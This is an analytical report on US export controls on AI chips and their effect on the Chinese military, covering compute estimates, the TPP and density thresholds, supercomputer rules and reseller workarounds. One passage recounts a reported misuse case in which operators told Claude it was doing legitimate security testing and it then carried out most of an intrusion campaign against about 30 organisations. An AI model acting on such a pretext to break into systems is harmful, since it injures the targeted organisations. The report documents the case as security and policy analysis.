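FitzGerald and colleagues don't give the number of chips, but their settings are enough to estimate an upper limit. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight in use, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. This model uses about 3.6 billion of its weights for any one token. The final version went through the data ten times. If every record had filled the maximum length of 4,096 tokens, that would make about 66 billion tokens:

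6 × 3.6 × 10^9 × 66 × 10^9 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 operations

Chang Guang's 16 chips could do that in about eight days. The true figure is probably several times lower, because most questions and answers are much shorter. The team also made more than 40 full runs to find good settings, most with a single pass through the data.

On the company's own tests of military knowledge, the small adapted model roughly matched GPT-5, a leading commercial model of the time. Across 12 comparisons (four tests at three levels of reasoning effort), it was significantly better in three, significantly worse in two and statistically tied in seven.

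Some of those ties are weak evidence. The cyber test has only 142 questions. At the medium setting, the small model's error rate on it was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but this counted as a tie because the uncertainty was so large. The company keeps the tests secret. It generated some of the questions with the same kind of software that produced the training data, and army officers then checked those questions. High scores show that the model has learned the content of military manuals, but not that it can plan an operation.

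One clear advantage of the adapted model over GPT-5 is that it works without a network. The published version, which has the same structure, produced 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, faster than most people read, and 262 on an RTX 5090. GPT-5's online service produced 155.

### Why chip controls don't follow a finished model

Finished models are easy to copy because they are files, often small ones. The largest CGEarthEye model and EdgeRunner's model would each fit on a cheap memory stick. Chang Guang's researchers wrote that they would publish their weights online, which would let any armed force with a few graphics cards use the result of those 150 days. Even a rule that tracked all 16 A800s perfectly would not affect those copies.

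The PLA appears to have benefited from this with language models. AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026) reports on a letter from the US House committee on China about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. The committee wrote that NVIDIA had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, and that DeepSeek's models were now part of PLA systems. It cited the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, which had studied PLA procurement documents and concluded that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek and planned to introduce it across its operations.

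Procurement documents are good evidence of what an army wants to buy, but weaker evidence of how well the purchases work in service. The committee was also arguing for tighter limits on chip sales. NVIDIA answered that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". That may be true of the chips needed to run DeepSeek, but it doesn't address the committee's point about training. The committee itself said that NVIDIA had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner before the military use began.

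An army that copies a trained model avoids the computing needed to train it. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, the company trained V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips for about two months. With 37 billion weights in use per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The full set of weights takes up 671 gigabytes in FP8, so three chips with as much memory as Blackwell Ultra could hold it, with some memory left for running the model.

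In an earlier case, reported by Reuters in November 2024, Chinese researchers adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Some of them worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team used only about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce that once the weights were public. The researchers described a prototype, and Reuters did not establish that the PLA had put it into service.

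Some companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. A military user can then send questions to the model without having the weights or the chips to run them. (Renting chips to train a new model is a separate problem, which the US government addressed in its November 2026 rule.) The company can watch for misuse and close accounts, which it cannot do with a copy running inside a military network. But monitoring works only if the company recognises misuse, and an officer who asks for a summary of a logistics manual looks like any other customer.

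### What only very large training runs provide

The last row of the table assumes that the chips sustain 40% of their rated FP8 speed.

| Training run | Chips | Time | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-carrying drones | 1 RTX 4090 | up to 8 hours | up to 2.4 × 10^18 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, fine-tuning only | not published | not published | up to 1.4 × 10^21 |
| CGEarthEye | 16 A800s | 150 days | 2.6 × 10^22 |
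| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | about 2 months | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10,000 Blackwell Ultras | about 2 months | 10^26 |

A very large training run produces a model that can handle tasks its developers never specifically prepared it for and carry out long tasks with many steps. The interceptor policy, by contrast, can only chase drones, and CGEarthEye needs labelled examples before it can find a new kind of object. FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company sells small models, accept that such models may be worse overall than the large online ones. Their tests cover single questions with known answers. Breaking into a network is much harder to reduce to a set of prepared questions, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

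Cyber operations provide some of the most direct evidence that this ability has military value. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80–90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The model broke into a few of the targets, but it also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

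Anthropic was investigating the misuse of its own product and published few technical details, so outsiders can't easily check the percentages. Still, the attackers chose an American service that could detect them and eventually shut them out, when they could have run a Chinese model on their own machines with no foreign company watching. Presumably the American model did the job better or with less effort. Leading models have become much more capable since then.

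American weapons scientists have made a similar choice with fewer risks. Los Alamos chose OpenAI's o3 for Venado when it could have installed a free model, and the fusion agents at Livermore also ran on commercial OpenAI models. These decisions show what experts prefer when they have a choice, but nobody has published a comparison, for a weapons laboratory or a military headquarters, of how much worse the work would have gone with a model like DeepSeek's.

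Large models also help produce small ones. Language models wrote and checked EdgeRunner's training data, so a developer with access to a better model can prepare better training data for a model that runs on a laptop. But when FitzGerald and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning written by a larger OpenAI model, the results got worse.

The advantage of a very large run doesn't last. FitzGerald and colleagues found that, on the narrow subject of military manuals, their laptop model had largely caught up with a version of GPT-5 that was less than three months old. An army that mainly wants such a tool can wait for the next free model. Waiting is a bigger disadvantage in cyber operations, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first.

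## How do export rules decide which chips are controlled?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which AI chips to control mainly by the figures on their data sheets. If a chip exceeds certain limits, an exporter needs a licence to send it to China and several dozen other countries, whoever the customer is. Officials have changed the figures they use several times since the 1990s, and each time they have had to guess what a military would do with the hardware. NVIDIA has repeatedly designed chips for China that fall just below the limits.

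### Speed limits for whole computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on limits for computer exports through a committee called CoCom, which closed in March 1994. By then they measured computers in millions of theoretical operations a second, a figure that combined arithmetic at different word lengths. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limits. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, raised the legal definition of a supercomputer from 195 million to 1,500 million theoretical operations a second in *Computers* (1994). By 2002 the limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 million.

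Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by connecting slower computers into a fast one. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

In 2006 the United States switched to a formula called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials had considered counting processors or using more elaborate formulas that included memory or link speed, but these options raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. Officials judged 64-bit speed the most meaningful measure. They also wanted to separate vector computers, which they thought much more valuable for national security, from all others.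 A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, which suits physics codes that work on regular grids.

APP = the sum, over all processors, of (weight × peak 64-bit speed in teraflops)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops. A computer with 100 non-vector processors, each running at 0.1 teraflops in FP64, scores 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3. With vector processors of the same speed, it would score 9.

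APP does not count arithmetic shorter than 64 bits. That made sense when the main military use of fast computers was simulation, but it gives odd results for AI hardware. With the lower weight, an H100 server's eight GPUs score about 161 and a B300 server's eight GPUs score about 3, although the B300 is the faster AI chip.

The limit on adjusted peak performance (APP) started at 0.75 weighted teraflops. It was 29 in 2022, and by October 2023 an increase to 70 was pending. APP still applies to whole computers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023, while the newer AI limits apply to single chips.

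### October 2022: arithmetic and links

BIS built its first broad control on AI chips around arithmetic speed and the links between chips. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

trillions of operations per second × bit length = 4,800 or more

total link speed to other chips, counting both directions = 600 gigabytes a second or more

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two examples of chips that just reach a score of 4,800. One does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, and the other does 300 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers. If a chip works in several formats, the exporter must use the highest score. The score is based on the highest speed the manufacturer advertises for dense matrices, so extra speed from skipping zeros doesn't count.

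Multiplying speed by bit length makes the score depend little on the number format, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8 and half as many in FP16, so it scores about 15,800 in both formats. Its FP64 matrix units, at 67 trillion operations a second, would score only 4,288 by themselves.

The link condition reflected a concern about training clusters, where slow links between chips make training take longer. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

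NVIDIA then made the A800, which has the A100's arithmetic speed but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. It also cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. The H800 still scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but exporters needed no licence because its links were too slow to meet the test. NVIDIA announced the H800 in March 2023 and had to stop exporting it that October, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group that favours tighter controls.

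Slower links between chips did little to prevent AI training. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside the control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek's engineers later trained V3 on H800s, and reduced the effect of the slower links by having the chips exchange data while they were calculating.

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

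BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023. It kept the score, with a clearer definition, and renamed it Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. In practice, TPP is the advertised dense speed times the number of bits.

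BIS also wanted to stop customers from buying larger numbers of weaker chips. CSET thinks officials would have liked to lower the limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but that alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and many gaming cards. BIS therefore added a measure of how much performance a manufacturer fits into each square millimetre:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

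The area used to work out density includes the chip's processing parts and their built-in memory, if they have modern three-dimensional transistors. It excludes separate memory stacks in the same package. A chip with a high density usually has a recent design, comes from an advanced factory, and uses less electricity for the same work.

For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the limits work like this:

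| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | full licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | advance notice |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | advance notice |

An exporter in the advance-notice group had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping, which gave officials time to object.

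If a manufacturer split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would score about 3,960, below the 2022 limit of 4,800, and together they would match one H100. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19 and all four would need a full licence. Putting several small chips on one circuit board doesn't help either, because exporters have to add up the scores of all the chips on the board. Splitting the design into ten chips on separate boards would avoid the controls, since each would score about 1,580, but connecting so many small chips would be expensive and inefficient.

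NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, used the same basic silicon as the H100 but with most of the arithmetic speed removed. Its 8-bit speed of 296 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold.

The next table applies each test to six NVIDIA chips, including some that NVIDIA released after the test. The speeds are NVIDIA's ratings, except for the H20's, which IFP and others have reported.

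| | TPP | Density | Links, GB/s | Memory, GB/s | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | Under both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | no licence | licence | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | no licence | licence | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | licence | licence | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | no licence | no licence | yes |
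| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | licence | licence | yes |
| B300 | at least 36,000 | over 20 | 1,800 | 8,000 | licence | licence | no |

The B300 figure uses FP8. Its 4-bit format gives a TPP of more than 50,000, and the exporter would have to report that one.

By TPP, the H20 has only 15% of the H100's performance, but IFP cites an estimate that it is about 20% faster at inference. The likely reason is that its memory bandwidth is about 19% higher. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new word and does little arithmetic with each of them, so its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. BIS had designed its test around training, at a time when inference mattered less to the development of new models. By 2025, developers were using inference on a large scale to generate training data and to let models reason for longer,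 and IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the test.

### January 2026: limits around the H200

BIS adopted a memory limit in January 2026, when it relaxed its export policy. Data-centre chips above the 2023 limits still needed a licence, but BIS would now review applications to export them to China case by case if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

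The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's ratings, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit quite close to that chip's score. Older chips such as the H100 also meet the performance limits, but the product must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

BIS tried to close some loopholes in the measurements. Exporters have to count all traffic between a chip and its working memory, wherever that memory is, unless they have already counted it as link traffic. They must explain any change in the specifications since the product launched. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment to confirm the figures.

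The rules now also use TPP to limit how much a company can export. For each product, the total TPP a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total it has shipped to customers in the United States. If the chips are identical, the company can export at most one to China or Macau for every two it has shipped to US customers.

The 2026 policy reflects a different idea of the danger from the rules of 2022 and 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to keep chips above a fixed level of performance away from China. Chinese companies may now get quite powerful chips so long as American companies have better ones and more of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem", a view that many in Congress disputed. Applicants must also confirm that the chips are not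 for military use, but the two speed limits do not help establish that.

### What counts as a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a separate rule for chips that will go into a Chinese supercomputer, and it covers many chips that are too slow to fall under the AI limits. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has good reason to believe, that the chips are going into such a machine. In its October 2022 rule, BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less, which is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

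The number of chips needed depends heavily on which of a chip's speeds counts. NVIDIA's GPUs support ordinary FP32 and a faster matrix format, TF32, which takes 32-bit numbers but multiplies them with roughly the precision of FP16. The definition doesn't mention TF32, so the table gives the number of chips for each format.

| Chips needed to reach the limit | 100 petaflops, FP64 | 200 petaflops, ordinary FP32 | 200 petaflops, TF32 |
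|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 1,490 | about 2,990 | about 400 |
| B300 | about 77,000 | about 2,670 | about 180 |
| H20 | about 100,000 | about 4,550 | about 2,700 |

The H100 count for FP64 uses the matrix units. With the general units, which most simulation codes need, it is about 2,940.

A cluster's volume also affects whether it counts as a supercomputer. IFP estimated that 2,703 H20s in standard racks, with aisles between them, would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet. At that spacing, the permitted volume would hold about 7,350 B300s, with a combined FP64 speed of less than 10 petaflops. Even NVIDIA's densest racks, which hold 72 chips each, would bring the total to little more than 20 petaflops. A B300 cluster therefore cannot qualify as a supercomputer under the 64-bit limit, but it qualifies under the 32-bit limit at less than half the size of many commercial clusters.

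The 64-bit limit is high for weapons work. A Chinese copy of Crossroads, the 30-petaflop machine at Los Alamos, would be too slow to count as a supercomputer under the rule.

One company also told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the operator of a Chinese computer could start below the limit and quietly add parts later, so the exporter would have to collect statements from every customer, however small. BIS replied that it did not expect exporters to collect such statements, but that they should examine the information they receive in the normal course of business. It also said that the definition covers processors working together in one place, not computers connected over long distances through the internet.

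### The H20 decision of April 2025

In April 2025, BIS used the supercomputer rule to stop sales of the H20, a chip that its speed limits did not cover. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s.

IFP had just argued that the sales were probably illegal. At about $12,000 each, the order came to roughly 1.33 million chips. To keep every cluster below 200 petaflops, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over at least 494 clusters, although AI companies normally prefer a few large ones. IFP also thought that Tencent had already broken the rule, because it appeared to have trained a model called Hunyuan-Large on H20s, and training it on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months.

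Both calculations count TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic. If only ordinary FP32 counts, the limit rises to about 4,550 chips and the order would fill about 290 clusters instead of 494, which is still hard to believe. The change weakens the case against Tencent more, because training on 4,550 chips would have taken roughly two and a half to five and a half months, which is not implausible for a large model. The same ambiguity affects DeepSeek, whose cluster IFP also considered a likely breach. Its 2,048 H800s provide about 1,000 petaflops in TF32 but only 137 in FP32.

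Under the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for a product by notifying the company that there is an "unacceptable risk" of its use in a supercomputer, or diversion to one. IFP's editors described BIS's notice to NVIDIA as a finding that H20 exports violated the rule, while NVIDIA told investors it was a new licence requirement that addressed the risk. NVIDIA expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The notice also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, neither of which was part of the October 2023 test.

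The H20 reportedly reaches only about 1 teraflop in FP64, so a cluster of 2,700 would have less than a tenth of the 64-bit speed of Crossroads. BIS had justified the supercomputer rule partly by citing nuclear and missile calculations, but here it applied the rule to a chip that is poor at those calculations and very good at running language models. The government agreed to license H20 sales again that summer.

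### Why one score cannot cover both uses

An export limit based on 64-bit speed would miss AI chips that are slow at 64-bit arithmetic, such as the B300. A limit based on total processing performance (TPP) can miss chips that suit physics calculations.

The 2023 test can miss chips used for weapons work. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, scores about 2,000 in TPP with a density of 2.5, too low to require either a licence or advance notice. Livermore used 17,280 of these chips in Sierra, its weapons supercomputer before El Capitan. A V100 does 7.8 teraflops in FP64, six times as many as a B300, although the B300's TPP is at least 18 times higher. Other rules would still require a licence to sell V100s to a Chinese weapons laboratory, but the exporter would have to know who the customer was.

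A newer chip could widen this gap. A chip that ran at 37 teraflops in FP64, and no faster in any other format, would score 37 × 64 = 2,368, the same as the H20. If it was also as large as the H20, it would pass the 2023 test, even though it would run most physics codes slightly faster than an H100. APP would cover a large enough server full of these chips, which is one reason to keep the older formula.

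The MI325X, a chip already on the market, shows the same problem with the January 2026 limits. AMD rates it at about 82 teraflops in general FP64, more than twice the H100's speed and about 60 times the B300's. BIS is willing to consider applications to sell the MI325X to China but presumes it will refuse those for the B300. Treating the B300 more strictly makes sense if the main worry is large AI models, but it is backwards if the worry is warhead simulation, where FP64 speed matters more.

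BIS could add a separate per-chip limit on FP64 performance. It would have to decide how to treat emulation, since the B300 has a low FP64 rating but can run dense matrix problems well with the Ozaki scheme. The limit would also cover chips that universities buy for weather and materials research.

All the limits also assume that military value rises with performance. A commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese weapons rely mainly on older Chinese-made chips, which US limits hardly affect. BIS accepted that this may be true of some weapons, but answered that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design new weapons. The computing needs of the US laboratories support that answer for simulation, but not for AI drone pilots or satellite image models, which developers have trained on very little hardware. An H100 also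 has the same total processing performance (TPP) whether a hospital or a missile designer uses it.

### Gaming cards and other civilian buyers

NVIDIA's RTX 4090, the gaming card used to train the net-carrying drones, has a TPP of about 5,300 and a density of 8.7, both higher than the A800's. A few dozen RTX 4090s could probably have done the work of Chang Guang's 16 data-centre chips, since the image models were small enough to fit in the cards' memory.

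BIS nevertheless applies looser rules to gaming cards. A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres is exempt from the AI limits if its TPP is below 4,800. Above that, it needs only advance notice for export to China, and no notice for countries such as Vietnam, according to CSET. Officials decide whether a chip is meant for data centres by looking at its advertising and at features such as fast connectors. The looser rules don't apply to military customers. NVIDIA later released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, which is below the 4,800 threshold.

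Without the exemption, the density limit would also cover consumer gaming cards. The RTX 4070 Ti, a mid-range card, has a TPP of about 2,600 on a small chip, which gives it the same density as the RTX 4090, so it would need a full licence under the data-centre limits. More consumer chips would exceed the limit every year, because each new generation packs more performance into the same area. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for the exemption, and asked the public for better ways to exclude chips that nobody would use to train large models.

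Lower limits also mean more paperwork for companies with no military connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected its first chip rules to add about 1,600 licence applications a year. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS generally planned to approve sales there unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, but exporters still had to apply and wait.

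Some of the burden comes from uncertainty about which products the rules cover. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 rules required checking or labeling tens of millions of separate products, parts and programs. Another expected smaller firms to refuse legal sales because they couldn't tell whether the rules applied. BIS rejected the complaint that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it rewrote the chip test partly to simplify the calculation.

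To control the RTX 4090 as strictly as the A800, BIS would have to require full licences for a card that millions of people buy to play games. Even then, the licence requirement would not cover the cards people already own, or slower cards that could train the same drone policy overnight.

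## Can rules that name military buyers keep chips away from them?

Rules that name military buyers stop American companies from selling to them openly, but they haven't stopped small purchases through resellers. China's nuclear weapons academy has been on a US blacklist since 1997, but it still obtained American chips at least a dozen times between mid-2020 and the start of 2023. The rules work best against a buyer that needs many chips in one place, and few known military orders are nearly that large.

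### Two ways to name a buyer

The Entity List is a public list of organisations, and sometimes addresses, that cannot receive American goods without special permission. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, the agency first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to cover almost any threat to US national security or foreign policy.

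A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, at times, Treasury Departments decides who goes on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Each entry states which goods need a licence and how strictly BIS will review applications.

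A second rule covers buyers even if they are not on a list. Under BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter needs a licence to send certain goods to China if it knows that they are intended for a military use or a military user. Military users include the armed forces, the national police, many intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. Military use includes helping to develop, produce, operate or repair military equipment. BIS's default is to refuse the licence.

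BIS also publishes a Military End-User List but warns exporters that its list of users in China is incomplete. A seller who finds no match still has to decide whether the customer is a military user.

The fastest AI chips need a licence for China whoever the customer is. Rules that name military buyers therefore matter most for hardware below the speed limits, such as the V100 and many gaming cards, and for chips like the H200 that BIS may now license for civilian customers.

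### What a seller has to check

Suppose an American distributor receives an order for 20 graphics cards from a trading company in Xi'an. The cards are slow enough to export to ordinary customers without a licence. The distributor first checks the company's name and address against the government's combined screening list. If the company is on the Entity List and its entry covers such goods, the distributor needs a licence, even if it is sure the cards will be used only for accounting.

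If there is no match, the distributor has to consider what it knows about the cards' purpose. As with other end-use controls, being aware of a high probability of military use counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts", according to the legal definition quoted by the compliance site FinIntegrity. BIS's *Know Your Customer Resources* lists red flags, such as a customer who is reluctant to explain what the product is for, turns down routine installation or training, or names a freight company as the final destination. Another is a product unrelated to the customer's business. BIS tells sellers not to "self-blind", so the distributor can't avoid asking.

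If a trading company tells a distributor that the cards are for a hospital, and nothing about the order suggests otherwise, the distributor can ship them. The trading company may then sell them to a missile laboratory. US rules require a licence for that second sale too, but buying or selling restricted American chips is legal in China, as The Japan Times' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite ban* (2024) points out. BIS can put the trading company on the Entity List, but that does little harm to a small firm whose owners can register a new one.

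The original seller is probably also safe from legal action. Daniel Gerkin, a trade lawyer interviewed in *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* (The Straits Times), thought the government would find it hard to pursue a manufacturer that had made enough checks. This is fair to honest sellers, but it means chips can reach a listed buyer without any American company breaking the law.

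Even BIS-licensed sales depend on such checks. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban* cites a New York Times report that the US government had approved roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s. One of them, New Matrix, had no clear physical presence at its listed address, and its owners had ties to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024.

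### Subsidiaries and successors

A list of names has traditionally covered only the companies on it, so a separate subsidiary of a listed company could keep buying. For example, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*, the United States listed the parent company of the server maker Inspur in 2023, and American companies including Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. BIS listed six of the subsidiaries in March 2025.

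In September 2025, BIS adopted a broader rule, known as the Affiliates Rule or the 50% Rule. It would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule adds the listed owners' shares together. In an example from The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, a company owned 30% by one listed organisation and 20% by another would be covered. Sellers would have to find out who owns each customer, which takes much longer than searching for a name.

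BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 and has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects this to the trade truce between the United States and China, in which China suspended its limits on rare earth mineral exports.

An ownership test would probably have covered Inspur's subsidiaries much sooner, but it might not cover a successor company. After the United States listed the server maker Sugon in 2019, former Sugon executives started Nettrix with Sugon's technology and many of its customers. The United States didn't list Nettrix until 2025. The 50% Rule would not have applied to Nettrix if Sugon owned less than half of it.

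### Why the military buyer is hard to isolate in China

Military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian technology for the armed forces, weakens the distinction between military and civilian buyers on which these rules depend. The PLA buys much of its AI from outside the traditional arms industry. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, mention PLA requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and software from the speech-recognition company iFlytek. All three companies have large civilian businesses, and iFlytek could use a chip it buys to improve a translation app, a military product or both.

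Universities are harder still to classify. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It also has a management school, which bought two H200s from a local supplier for about $123,000 in October 2026 despite the listing, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Listing the whole university is the only practical way to cover its missile laboratories, since a server can move between buildings, but it also subjects business students to a rule meant for missile research.

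Most universities have weaker connections to the military. The research group C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS flagged it because the university has supplied a ship design institute that belongs to China's state-owned naval shipbuilder. Remote control of cranes is a believable civilian project, so an exporter who knew about both the project and the naval connection would still have to guess whether the university counted as a military user, or whether these chips would support a military use.

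Sanctioned buyers can also use resellers. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study of 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020, found suppliers that "make a business out of sourcing foreign data or components" for sanctioned defence companies and PLA units. These firms exist partly because of the rules, since a reseller can earn a margin by buying for a laboratory that can't buy directly.

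NVIDIA's larger commercial partners in China also have military customers. In The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, Sam Bresnick of CSET said that NVIDIA's products appear to play a role in Chinese military modernisation even if the company doesn't sell to the PLA.

Military-civil fusion doesn't make every Chinese company an arm of the PLA, but sellers have difficulty telling which customers do military work, because a purely civilian company and one with a military sideline may place identical orders.

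### Ninety-seven chips from 2020

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published a few months before the October 2022 controls, gave the first detailed count of the PLA's AI chip orders. CSET researchers went through 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had released in 2020, and found 24 contracts for AI chips, with 97 identifiable chips. The count included graphics processors and other types of chip that can train AI models. American companies had designed nearly all 97.

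Seven suppliers had won these contracts, and none was on a US list of restricted buyers. CSET judged that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed a licence under the rules at the time. Regulators did not know of the suppliers, and the chips were not yet under a general control. The researchers concluded that cracking down on the suppliers would become a game of "whack-a-mole", and they recommended controls based on what a chip can do. BIS adopted such controls in October.

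The study is much better evidence of how the PLA buys chips than of how many it buys. Its sample of 97 chips is very small. The PLA doesn't publish its most secret purchases, many records don't name the chip inside a product, and complete AI systems from universities or private companies contain chips that never appear in a military contract.

The researchers also looked for military orders of AI chips designed in China by companies such as Huawei. CSET reports that they found none, but that finding is now out of date.

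### The nuclear weapons academy

The China Academy of Engineering Physics should have been among the easiest buyers to exclude. It develops China's nuclear weapons and was one of the first Chinese organisations on the Entity List. In June 2020 the Commerce Department extended the listing to ten more organisations that the academy owned or ran, and to 17 aliases.

*China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023), a Wall Street Journal review of the academy's procurement documents, found that the academy had obtained chips from Intel, NVIDIA and other American companies at least a dozen times in two and a half years. Small Chinese companies filled most of the orders. Many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, which is used to model nuclear explosions as well as ordinary airflow. Anyone could buy some of the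 same chip models on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

The largest order described, a tender from November 2020, sought systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 NVIDIA chips. Only four of the 49 were V100s, the chip in Livermore's old Sierra supercomputer. Four V100s have about a thousandth of the FP64 speed of the Crossroads supercomputer at Los Alamos. They are too slow for a warhead programme's largest simulations, but a small group could use them to develop and test code, or to run modest simulations many times with different inputs.

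Lin and Strumpf also found 34 research papers from the academy over ten years that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts thought at least seven of them could help maintain a nuclear stockpile, including six about laser fusion. The papers show the chips in use, which purchase records can't do, and they show that the hardware was ordinary. One paper from 2022, for example, used a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 gaming card with about a twentieth of the FP64 speed of a V100.

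NVIDIA answered that these were general-purpose chips found in personal computers, and that no company could track every PC. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" for sales abroad. Both points are reasonable for gaming cards but weaker for the V100, which NVIDIA sold for data centres and workstations in much smaller numbers.

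The listing failed to keep small quantities of common chips from the academy. It may still have prevented larger purchases, but the documents don't show what the academy would have bought if it could have ordered directly from NVIDIA.

### Orders after the 2022 controls

It is harder to tell where chips bought after the October 2022 controls came from. Reuters reviewed tender documents in January 2024 and found more than 100 that involved the A100, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Despite sanctions, Chinese military, universities, and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs*. Harbin Institute of Technology, which is under US restrictions, bought six A100s to train a language model. Tsinghua University, which is not known mainly for military work, bought about 80. Most of the tenders required suppliers to deliver and install the chips before being paid, so the chips were probably delivered.

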